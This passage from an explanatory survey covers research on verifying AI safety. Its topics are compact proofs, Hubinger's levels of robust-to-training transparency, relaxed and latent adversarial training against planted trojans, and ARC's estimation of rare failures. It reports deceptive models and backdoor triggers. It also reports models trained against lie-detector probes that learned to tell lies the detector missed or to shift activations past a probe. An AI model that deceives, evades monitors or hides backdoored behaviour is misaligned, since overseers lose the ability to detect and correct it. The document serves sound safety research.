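*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the approach to language models, one layer at a time. For GPT-2, it proves limits on how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can be from the real activations when synonyms replace words in a sentence. The limits get worse in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger errors there, so the verifier's looseness is not the only cause. Further training to make the autoencoder easier to verify cut the proven limit in a middle layer by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when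 words were replaced with synonyms. This instability may come largely from GPT-2 itself, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next token 21% of the time.

### From average accuracy to a safety claim

Most compact proofs so far concern average accuracy on toy tasks, but a worst-case safety claim would have to cover every input. The method can be adapted to such claims because it already divides the inputs into cases and bounds the model's performance on the worst input in each. Gross told Filan that one could weight the cases differently, or require that none of them fail, without changing the proof strategy. The resulting bounds might be much worse.

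For the average network that finds the largest of four numbers, the cubic proof cannot rule out errors on about 790,000 lists, although the network is wrong on only about 13,000. Someone could run the network on all 790,000 and find every failure. With 20 numbers, the proof cannot rule out errors on about 12% of 10³⁶ lists. That is far too many to run, and an attacker could choose any of them.

A safety claim also requires proving that certain behaviour is absent, which interpretability researchers rarely attempt. Gross compared this to showing that nothing in a person's body acts like a deadly poison, including those that kill in tiny doses. He said existing techniques are "nowhere close" to ensuring that a network will never do a particular thing.

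Gross does not expect compact proofs about current deployed models, except perhaps proofs that run the model on nearly every input and skip some near-duplicates. He sees no fundamental obstacle to compact proofs if developers are willing to change the model, which he thinks they might do where the stakes are extremely high. They could train the model to fit the partial explanation they already have, or use what they learn from it to have an AI write a simpler system from scratch. For most purposes, Gross would rather have a general model write ordinary code and then prove that the code is safe, because the code would be much smaller and easier to reason about than the model.

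## Transparency tools that stay accurate when a model is trained on them

Inspection, like compact proofs, looks more feasible if developers are willing to change the model. To show that a finished network contains no dangerous mechanism, an inspector must search all of it. A developer who still controls the training could instead add a penalty whenever a transparency tool detects the mechanism, so that gradient descent removes it. This works only if the tool stays accurate while the model is trained to lower the penalty. Hubinger calls this property robust-to-training transparency in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*.

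If inspectors happen to find deception in a finished model, the developers can change the training and try again. But when the next model passes the inspection, they have no reason to believe that the deception is gone rather than undetectable. With a transparency tool that stays accurate under training, a clean reading would mean that the deception is gone. The developers would also get feedback throughout training. Hubinger argues that without such a tool they have to get a model's internal structure right on the first try, and he is very sceptical that people can do that with almost anything.

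Some properties are also easier to specify inside a model than in its behaviour. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives two examples in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026): whether a model did something for the right reasons, and whether it behaved well only because it knew it was being trained or watched. A developer who sees only the outputs can hardly base rewards on either.

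### The gold-coin example

Suppose a tool reports that a model cares about gold coins, and the developers add a penalty to the loss whenever the tool reports this. Training may produce a model that no longer cares about gold coins, or one that still does but in a way the tool no longer detects. Hubinger calls the tool robust to training if it rules out this false reading.

Gradient descent can produce either of these outcomes, because both lower the loss. Most experiments use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Suppose two activations equal 1 whenever the model is pursuing gold coins, but the probe reads only one. Gradient descent can then remove the penalty by setting that activation to 0, while the other continues to drive the behaviour. Researchers often call this an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes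 a target.

A more modest aim is to train a model to be readable, as Gao and colleagues did by training transformers with very few non-zero weights. Readability makes it easier for developers to find out whether a model has learned to seek gold coins, but it does not let them control whether it does. A tool that stays accurate under training gives them that control, because they can train the model on what the tool reports.

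### Hubinger's eight levels

Hubinger arranges transparency problems into eight levels, based on how much of the model the tools cover and how accurate the tools stay when the model is trained on them.

| Level | What the tools cover | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Best-case inspection | Chosen parts | Can people understand individual parts of a trained model? |
| 2. Best-case training process | Chosen parts | Can people understand why training produced those parts? |
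| 3. Best-case robust-to-training | Chosen parts | Can developers train on a tool's reading of a part and still trust it? |
| 4. Worst-case inspection | The whole of a non-deceptive model | Can people settle whether a structure exists anywhere? |
| 5. Worst-case training process | The whole of a non-deceptive model | Can people see when and why such a structure develops? |
| 6. Worst-case robust-to-training | The whole of a non-deceptive model | Can developers reliably train a structure out of the model? |
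| 7. Worst-case training process | The whole of a deceptive model | Can people detect deception as it develops? |
| 8. Worst-case robust-to-training | The whole of a deceptive model | Can developers train the deception away? |

People cannot explain how a part developed until they understand the part, so level 2 depends on level 1. Hubinger expects level 3 to depend on level 2. If researchers know why gradient descent changed a particular weight, they can see whether the change removed the unwanted property or exploited a flaw in the tool. He expects progress on the lower levels to speed up work on the higher ones, but does not expect anyone to solve the levels cleanly one after another.

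One way to reach level 4 would be to understand more and more parts of a model until all of it is understood. Hubinger thinks it would probably be easier to go through level 3. Developers could use a tool that is robust for individual parts to train the whole model to be transparent, and inspectors would then search the resulting network. So far this is only a conjecture. The sparse transformers come closest to this approach, but they are very expensive to train and run.

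Hubinger calls level 6 the tipping point, where solving alignment starts to seem "solidly within reach". Developers could then name a structure and be confident that training had kept it out of the whole model. For problems other than deception, they would only have to know which structures to exclude, which he considers easier than building the tools.

Levels 4 and 5 are less useful than they look because the tools are reliable only if the model is not deceptive, and developers without better tools could not tell whether it was. Tools that also work on deceptive models are even harder to build, since Hubinger expects a model that is trying to evade inspection to defeat them more easily than gradient descent would. Level 6 may offer a way around this.

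### Precursor checking

Developers could use a level 6 tool to detect and prevent something a model needs before it can become deceptive, rather than look for deception itself. Hubinger calls this precursor checking. His example is how far ahead a model plans. A model that behaves well during training in order to act differently afterwards has to plan past the end of training. If developers could keep its planning horizon short from the start, it might never become deceptive, and they would then not need a tool that works on deceptive models.

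The weak point is the assumption that a model needs the precursor to become deceptive, since the check will miss any model that can become deceptive without it. Even the example of a long horizon is doubtful, because a model with a short horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself and so behave like one with a long horizon. Whether the precursor is necessary would be hard to settle by experiment, since finding it in a hundred deceptive models would not rule out a deceptive model without it. A short horizon could also make a model less useful, because long tasks require planning.

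### Relaxed adversarial training

In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which the model fails, and the developers train the model to do better on them. This cannot help if nobody can construct the input, as with Filan's model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. Christiano therefore proposed relaxing the adversary's task, so that it only has to describe such an input. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) turns this into a training scheme with the following steps:

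1. The adversary proposes a description D of possible inputs, such as "the text contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls this a pseudo-input.
2. An overseer estimates P(D), the probability that an input in deployment fits the description.
3. The overseer examines the model with transparency tools and estimates P(U | D), the probability that the model would behave unacceptably on such an input.
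4. Training changes the model to lower the product P(D) × P(U | D), while the adversary learns to find descriptions that raise it.

"Unacceptable" has a narrow meaning here, so honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest both count as acceptable. The hope is that always behaving acceptably is not much harder for a model than performing its task.

The product is the probability that an input fits the description and the model misbehaves on it. It cannot exceed the model's total probability of misbehaving, and it equals that total if the description covers every input that causes misbehaviour. A good enough adversary therefore brings the penalty close to this total, which is what developers care about and includes failures that no test could trigger.

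Suppose the overseer thinks that the factors of RSA-2048 will turn up in one input in a million. If the tools reveal a mechanism that reacts to these factors, the overseer might put the chance of misbehaviour on such an input at 90%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 9 in 10 million. If the tools clearly show that there is no such mechanism, the overseer might put the chance at one in 100,000, which gives a product of one in 100 billion. If the model is unreadable, the overseer can't rule the mechanism out and might say 5%. The penalty is then 5,000 times higher than for the readable model without the mechanism, even if the unreadable one is harmless. Training therefore favours models that the overseer can understand.

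The scheme depends on the third step, because if the overseer underestimates the danger of certain models, training will tend to find them. Hubinger considers a different condition the most critical. There must be a capable model that is not too hard for training to find and that can convince the overseer, with high confidence, that it is acceptable. He sees little chance of the scheme working without a transparency method that makes this possible.

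In his version, the overseer is a person who can consult the model, because an unaided person could not follow what a very capable model is doing. A model that has gone wrong could then corrupt its own oversight. One remedy he suggests is to consult an older version of the model that people already trust. Even if this worked, the guarantee would be heuristic, because it would rest on the overseer's estimates rather than on a proof.

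### Latent adversarial training

Nobody has yet built an overseer that can make these estimates. The nearest thing in practice is latent adversarial training, in which the adversary changes the model's activations directly. Let f be the part of the network that turns an input x into activations at some layer, and g the part that turns those activations into an output. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, choose the weights to minimise

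the sum over examples of max L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with the size of δ at most ε.

Here y is the desired output and L is the loss. For each example, the adversary looks for the change δ that increases the loss the most, and the model is then trained to give the right output despite that change. If a model contained a switch that turned on when the factors of RSA-2048 appeared, the adversary could flip the switch without knowing the factors. The limit ε is necessary because an adversary that could change the activations by any amount could force any output from any model.

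A proof that no permitted change to the activations could cause a failure would cover every input whose activations fell inside the tested region, including unforeseen inputs. Latent adversarial training provides no such proof, because its adversary searches step by step and can miss the worst change. Triggering a dangerous behaviour might also require a larger change than ε allows. Some changes produce activations that no real input could cause, so part of the training effort may go into preventing failures that could never occur.

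To test the method, Casper and colleagues planted trojans, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They then trained the models on clean data and checked whether the trojans survived. In an image classifier, latent adversarial training improved the trade-off between accuracy and resistance to trojans by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training when the trigger was a small patch in the picture, but by only 1.5% more when it was a natural feature.

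The results for Llama-2-7B-chat, a language model from Meta, are more worrying. Casper and colleagues planted the same eight trojans in two experiments with different training data. Latent adversarial training removed the trojans better in one experiment, and ordinary adversarial training removed them better in the other. With some settings, both methods entrenched a trojan further. The researchers could see this because they knew the triggers, but a developer who didn't know the trigger could not have told whether the training had worked.

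In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) have the adversary push the model towards a particular harmful response. They tested this on Llama 3 8B with six attacks meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The attack that worked best on the original model succeeded 49% of the time. Training the model to refuse reduced this to 14%, and adding adversarial changes to the word representations and deeper activations during this training reduced it to 7%. The combined method took about nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, and the researchers could still get past the model's defences by hand. They also report that the method helped remove trojans when the trigger was unknown, although developers still need a rough idea of the response they want to remove.

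More recent work extends the method but doesn't change what it can guarantee. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation it needs, but the experiments cover only classifiers. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies the method to statements about personality. The adversary pushes the model to agree with undesirable statements, and training teaches the model to disagree anyway.

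### A lie detector in the training signal

Several recent experiments test whether a transparency tool stays accurate when a model is trained on the tool's output. They include a probe's reading in the training signal, then check by other means whether the model has changed or only the reading. Latent adversarial training does not test this, because it does not use a tool's output about the model.

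In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. The prompt always contains the facts, so it is clear which answer is a lie. They used 5% of the examples to train a probe as a lie detector, then labelled the rest as if human raters preferred lies they did not notice. An undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The language model GPT-4o judged the trained models' honesty.

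The outcome depended on the training method and on how many lies the detector caught. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores. In DPO, it learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and never tries out answers of its own.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
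| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The model must have learned to tell the kind of lie that the detector missed, because the points alone do not explain the 93%. If the detector catches a fraction t of lies at random, the average lie earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points, which beats the single point for the truth only if t is below one third. At 57%, the average lie would earn about 0.3 points, so honesty should have earned more. GRPO gave the model the chance to try many answers and find lies that the detector missed, which DPO did not.

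Cundy and Gleave also varied the penalty for drifting away from the original model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty mattered much less. The original models had already had some honesty training, so a strong penalty may have worked partly by preserving that honesty.

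They recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a training method with little exploration, a strong constraint that keeps the model close to an honest one, and a separate detector that is not used in training. These conditions keep the rate of lying low but do not eliminate it. Even the best GRPO model in the table lied in 8% of its answers, and lying undetected still earned the highest reward.

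### Fixed and updated probes

Cundy and Gleave's detector affected only the labels. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) goes further and makes probes the only signal for better behaviour. A probe gives each token's activations h a score z(h), which is positive if the probe detects harmfulness or dishonesty. The model receives a penalty of

max(0, 1 + z(h)),

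which disappears once the score is at or below −1. Gradient descent works directly through the probe, so it has exact information about how to lower the score. A further term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless requests.

With a fixed probe, the method failed much as the gold-coin example suggests. The penalty fell to zero, but the models, which started without safeguards, kept complying with harmful requests. Their activations had crossed the probe's boundary without their behaviour changing much. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmful compliance fell substantially.

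Updated probes also made Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, more honest. The test measured whether its answers under pressure contradicted beliefs it had stated elsewhere. Its honesty score rose from 47% to 63% with a single linear probe, and to 75% with a group of linear probes that each had to be satisfied. Its general ability stayed about the same. The model's behaviour did change, but it still failed the test a quarter of the time, so it is far from being unable to lie.

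The researchers then trained new probes on the finished models. These separated honest from dishonest text almost as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random unwanted example higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For harmfulness, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.90, also close to the original. This is encouraging, but the main check used prepared texts like those in the probes' training data. That check shows that the models still represent the difference between such texts, but not necessarily that a probe would catch the lies they still tell.

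A model can also get a low probe score without giving a good answer. The models trained against harmfulness probes explicitly refused in at most 1% of cases, and often they reinterpreted the request or produced broken text. When a user asked one of them how to make a bomb, it offered a recipe for chicken fajitas as a "bomb dish". After the honesty training, however, answers stayed coherent and relevant.

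### Keeping the probe accurate

A probe can also stay useful without being updated. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B write five answers to each of 10,000 toxic comments. Either a probe or an ordinary text classifier picked the least and most toxic answers to each comment, and they used DPO to train the model to prefer the least toxic one. They kept some probes out of this training and trained others afterwards.

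| Judge of the answers | Toxic answers after training | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Before training, 23% of the answers were toxic. Surprisingly, training on the probe's choices left toxicity easier to detect than training on the classifier's choices. Wehner and Fritz suspect that training favours keeping the relevant information in the model's activations if the probe's judgements depend on it. They ran each experiment only once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% could easily be due to chance. When they used the probe as a direct penalty instead, it hardly reduced toxicity, and the probes used in training became slightly less accurate, although new probes still worked well.

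Another option is to apply the probe to a model that isn't being trained. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to correct its own false statements. They computed the reward by applying a probe to the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. The new model could therefore raise its reward only by writing different text.

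The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Of this reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own, 35 came from the rest of the text becoming more accurate when corrections were inserted as the model wrote, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a separate model with web search, checked the claims. Without inserted corrections, the trained model still made about 63 claims per answer, as many as before training, so it had not simply become more cautious. The probe worked equally well on the trained model's own activations.

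This is good evidence that the reward improved the text, and computing the reward cost about a ninetieth of what using Gemini would have cost. But the frozen copy falls short of what Hubinger wants, because it can't detect a mechanism in the new model that has not yet affected its text, and a worst-case guarantee has to cover such mechanisms. Prasad and colleagues also think it plausible that the model would learn to evade the probe if they trained it harder.

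### Whether to train on these tools at all

Many safety researchers oppose training a model on transparency tools because they want to save those tools for a final check. A model trained on a detector may learn to pass its check without losing the behaviour the detector is meant to find. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. One commenter on Nanda's post wrote that companies tend to use a helpful method until someone shows that it causes concealment, but should have to show that it doesn't before they use it.

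Nanda replies that developers already train on imperfect measures of behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether internal measures are worse. He adds that interpretability is a broad field, so training on one tool won't necessarily break the others. He does not yet know of a lie detector he trusts as a final check, so training this way may lose less than critics fear. He argues that researchers should find out what happens, but does not claim that companies should train their best models this way.

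He also explains why some uses may be safer than others. Gradient descent usually finds the easiest solution. If a model can do its task well without the unwanted property, a moderately good probe may be enough to steer training away from it. If the model can only do well by having the property, gradient descent will keep favouring changes that evade the probe, so the probe has to be very robust. Cundy and Gleave's experiment is an example of this harder case, because undetected lies always received a higher reward than the truth.

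Nanda worried most about updating probes repeatedly. He expected this to work better but eventually produce models that no probe can read. A commenter objected that if a model has shifted its representations once in a way that a new probe can follow, it may well keep doing so. The later experiments with Llama, Mistral and Qwen support the commenter's view so far, since new probes still worked after many updates. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* leaves open what would happen under the stronger optimisation that Nanda had in mind.

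*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* cites the human brain as a precedent for this kind of training. People feel rewarded or distressed when they merely believe that a distant friend is happy or suffering, so the reward system must respond to activity inside the brain's learned model of the world. But the post agrees with critics of straightforward versions of this training for language models.

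### Whether probes are the right starting point

All these experiments reach level 3 at best. Each concerns one property for which the researchers had thousands of labelled examples, and each probe reads only certain layers. None can show that the property is absent from the rest of the network, so level 6 is still far off.

One commenter on Hubinger's post doubted that work on the lower levels would lead to robust tools or whole-model checks, arguing that both need fundamentally different principles from the study of individual parts. Researchers would first have to find natural boundaries inside a network, where one section affects the rest only through a narrow channel, so that they could rule out every other interaction. They would then need a reliable way to connect the structures inside a section with the things in the world they represent. They could instead look only for goals, world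 models and search, but they would need mathematical definitions that fit every dangerous form of these.

The failure of fixed probes supports part of this criticism. A probe finds a pattern that accompanies dishonesty in its training examples, but the pattern may stop accompanying dishonesty once gradient descent starts changing the network. Updating the probe restores the match only for the examples the developers have. A definition of the kind the commenter wants would stay correct however the network changed, but nobody has one yet. In his reply, Hubinger did not defend his ordering, but said he would be very happy if the post provoked such disagreement and encouraged the commenter and others to draw up their own trees.

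## Estimating rare failures from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, is looking for a method between proof and testing. A proof has to allow for all the errors lining up in the worst possible way, which makes its bounds useless for large networks, and testing misses any failure too rare to turn up in the sample. ARC wants an algorithm that reads a model's weights and estimates the probability of a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate.

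ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains how this would fit into training. Let M be the model and C a catastrophe detector, which outputs 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. C could be a group of trusted models that examine each output at length, which would be too slow for every output in deployment. An adversary looks for a distribution D of inputs x on which the average of C(M(x)), the probability of catastrophe, is high, and the developers train M to lower that average. The scheme resembles relaxed adversarial training, except that a calculation replaces the overseer's judgement.

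The adversary only needs a distribution that contains some dangerous inputs, and does not have to find one. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until its inputs convince it that the year is 2032. Testers could write fake newspaper articles from 2032, but they would probably get some detail wrong, such as the president's name. They could instead choose the name and other details at random. Nearly all the articles would still look fake, but a few might be convincing, and a good estimator would detect their small probability from the weights, even if nobody knew which articles they were.

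### Presuming independence

ARC's estimators rely on heuristic arguments, which are calculations that estimate a number without proving the estimate correct. The most important is the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason they are related.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post from ARC, illustrates this with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, is scored +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. With no reason to expect more of one kind, the first estimate of the average score is zero. If a check of 100 numbers then finds 60 scores of +1 and 40 of −1, the usual sampling estimate is 20/100 = 0.2, which assumes that the other numbers resemble these. Under the presumption of independence, the 100 results are no evidence about any other number, so the estimate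 for each unchecked number stays at zero and the estimated average is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002.

The second estimate is much better. Mathematicians have proved that the average approaches zero as the range grows, and the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, implies that the scores cancel about as well as random signs would.

ARC calls an estimator mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, though ARC has no formal definition of the term. If a model behaves well on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimator counts those inputs as safe but concludes nothing about the rest unless the weights provide a reason to. A deceptive model's good behaviour in tests would therefore not count as evidence that it is safe on other inputs. The rule also applies inside the network. If two neurons were active together on 100 samples, the estimator may not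 assume that they usually are.

The presumption can also fail. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each true half the time, independently, and a circuit computes "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)". Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating the brackets as independent gives a probability of 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both brackets and only three inputs have to be true. Once someone points out the shared input, the calculation can take it into account. ARC believes that whenever a heuristic estimate is badly wrong, there is a fairly short explanation that could be used to correct it in the same way. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle.

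### Three conditions of one in a million

Suppose that inspecting C reveals that it outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, and that each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding even one such catastrophe by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, or 2.7 million years for a service that handles a billion requests a day. Measuring each of the three conditions separately is feasible. A million runs should produce about one example of a condition, and ten million should produce about ten, which is enough to estimate its probability to within roughly a third.

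The estimate depends on the conditions being independent. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, gives a counterexample in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025). A model behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties were independent, the probability of catastrophe would be 8 in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also write untrue ones. If the three properties always occurred together, the probability would be 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation comes from the people who write prompts, so it may not be visible in the model's weights.

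### First experiments on transformers

ARC first tested the idea on transformers with one to four layers, in experiments that Hilton describes and ran with Gabriel Wu. The prompts were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the "catastrophe" was that the model gave the highest probability to a particular next token, such as "tree". Hilton and Wu picked tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

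ARC's best method applied the presumption of independence at the end of the network. It ran the model on a sample of prompts, split each prompt's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part, so 100,000 runs would yield 10 billion artificial examples. A sorting trick let it count the examples that would produce "tree" without checking each one.

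This worked better than ordinary sampling but not as well as importance sampling, which needs no understanding of the network's mechanism. Importance sampling searches for prompts likely to produce the rare token, draws them more often than they would naturally occur, and gives each hit less weight to compensate. If it draws a prompt a million times too often, each hit counts as a millionth of one. Matolcsi calls the outcome a negative result for ARC's methods.

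Importance sampling only works if the search can find prompts that cause the event. Cryptographic hash functions are easy to compute, but nobody knows a quick way to find an input whose hash begins with a long row of zeros. If a model failed only on such an input, the search would not find it, but the check for that input would still be somewhere in the weights. Hilton therefore still expects methods that use the weights to outperform importance sampling eventually. In the experiments, though, ARC's method used only the last layer and ignored the computation that led up to it.

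### The matching sampling principle

ARC then went back to simpler networks and set itself a clearer standard: with the same amount of computation, a mechanistic estimator should be at least as accurate as sampling. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that this is always possible. In its simplest form, it says that every network design has an estimator G, and every list of weights θ has an explanation π of at most about the same length as θ, such that for any tolerance ε:

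- G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
- G is mechanistic.

The limits on time and error match what sampling achieves. For example, with ε = 0.01, G may use as much computation as 10,000 runs, and its squared error must be at most 1/10,000 of the variance.

This version has a loophole, because π could contain the answer. ARC closes it by requiring the same explanation to help with many questions. The network receives an additional random input c, and G has to estimate the network's average output for that c. G's accuracy, averaged over all c, has to match that of sampling, which is not possible if π only stores a single number.

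The explanation only has to be usable by G, not by people, so it could be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. This differs greatly from the work of Gao, Bushnaq and their colleagues, who want descriptions that a person can read. ARC thinks the structure of large networks is generally too complex for such descriptions.

An example illustrates why calculation should always be able to match sampling. Suppose a simple heuristic argument estimates that a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs has an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling would take about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the difference arises because parts of the circuit share inputs, the explanation can include this fact, and G needs no runs. If instead only the first ten inputs matter, and by chance the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations, the explanation only has to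 identify those inputs, and G can try all 1,024 combinations. If G has time for only 512 of them, it will do just slightly better than sampling. ARC therefore promises only to match sampling in general, but hopes to beat it by a wide margin on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

An explanation is useful only if it can be found. In the "train and explain" version of the principle, a second algorithm builds the explanation π while the model is being trained, using at most about as much computation as the training itself. If that worked, making the model safe would roughly double the computation needed for training.

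### Carrying a distribution through the layers

ARC's most successful estimator so far uses cumulant propagation. It summarises the distribution of the activations with numbers called cumulants, which it passes from layer to layer much as a verifier passes intervals. The first-order cumulants are averages. The second-order ones are variances and covariances, and a covariance measures how two activations vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal, bell-shaped distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal.

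A small example shows the method at work. Draw x₁ and x₂ independently from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y = ReLU(b − a).

This is the network that the verifier handled earlier, except for the last ReLU. The aim now is to find the average of y without running the network on any input.

1. The sum and the difference of the inputs are both normal, with mean 0 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. Their covariance is 1 − 1 = 0, so they are independent.
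2. When ReLU receives a normal number with mean 0 and variance σ², its output has mean σ/√(2π) and variance σ²(1/2 − 1/(2π)). With σ² = 2, both a and b have mean 0.564 and variance 0.682.
3. It follows that b − a has mean 0 and variance 0.682 + 0.682 ≈ 1.363.
4. Treating b − a as normal and using the formula for the mean again gives √1.363/√(2π) ≈ 0.466.

The true average is 0.399, so the estimate is 17% too high. The mistake comes from step 4, because b − a is not normal. It is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both ReLUs are off. Its fourth-order cumulant partly captures this, and including it lowers the estimate to 0.442.

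The approximation is much better in wide layers, because each number entering a ReLU is a sum of many terms, and such sums are usually close to normal. If 256 independent units like a and b contributed to the sum instead of two, the fourth-order correction would shrink from 5% to 0.04%.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general algorithm. The algorithm replaces each activation function with the polynomial that fits it best for a normally distributed input with the right mean and variance, because there are known rules for the cumulants of polynomials. It then tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K. A layer of 256 units has 65,536 second-order cumulants, about 17 million third-order ones and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, so the amount of computation rises steeply with K. Storing them more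 compactly saves a factor of about 256 at the higher orders.

They also have to treat each unit's variance separately from the covariances between units, because in a wide random network only the covariances are small. When the researchers treated both the same way, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

### Results on random networks

Sampling to tolerance ε takes about 1/ε² runs, and each run of an MLP of width n takes about n² operations per layer, so the total time is proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reduces this to n/ε². The theorem applies to random weights, a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and values of ε no larger than about 1/n. It bounds the average error over random weights, so some networks may have larger errors.

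The researchers tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, comparing it with sampling at the same number of arithmetic operations. The method did about 1,000 times better with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Errors accumulate across layers, and higher-order cumulants help only if the network is wide enough for its depth. The method also often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not optimised the program for speed.

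ARC acknowledges that the method breaks down as networks get deeper. From May to September 2026, it ran a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to find better algorithms. The first task used networks with eight hidden layers and limited computation to the equivalent of running each network on about 33,000 inputs. Entries could use sampling, although ARC expected the best ones to avoid it. *predicting a network without running*, by the contestant jamesrahenry, describes networks with 32 layers.

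The result most relevant to safety is about rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a switch that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, an event with a probability of one in 570,000 would usually not appear, so the sampling estimate would be zero. If it appeared once, the estimate would be 100 times too high. The new algorithm's typical error at such probabilities was under 30%, and it beat every other method they tried down to probabilities of about one in 57 million.

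This is impressive, but it is not much like finding a hidden trigger. In a random network, an output gets above 3 because many small contributions happen to add up, and cumulants describe such sums well. Unlike a random network, a deceptive model would contain a specific mechanism that training had put there.

### Training on the estimate

Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can lower it directly. ARC calls this mechanistic training. If a dangerous event occurs on one input in a billion and training uses 100 million inputs, the event has about a 90% chance of never occurring during training. Ordinary gradient descent then gets no signal to make it less likely. A good mechanistic estimate would include the event from the start, so training could reduce its probability even if it never occurred.

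The only demonstration so far is small. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using their estimate of the difference between the two outputs. The smaller network learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary gradient descent, possibly because the estimates are reliable only for random networks and the smaller network stops being random as it learns. The experiment did not involve a rare dangerous event.

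### From random to trained networks

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation after each step of gradient descent, so that the estimator stays accurate throughout training. ARC does not have the inductive step yet and expects it to be much harder than the base case.

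However, training can make particular high-order relations among activations important. For example, a unit might respond only to a certain combination of 30 signals, which an algorithm that tracks relations among at most four activations could miss. The explanation would have to specify which of the astronomically many higher-order relations to include. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, so that methods for random networks apply again.

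ARC has made partial progress on MLPs with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained. But *A Mike's-Eye View* says that nobody at ARC fully understands even one non-trivial example of turning structure into an explanation, and calls continued failure on simple examples "a huge red flag". ARC's *AlgZoo* offers trained networks with only 8 to 1,408 parameters as difficult test cases for attempts to explain networks completely.

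### Real inputs and a detector that can be fooled

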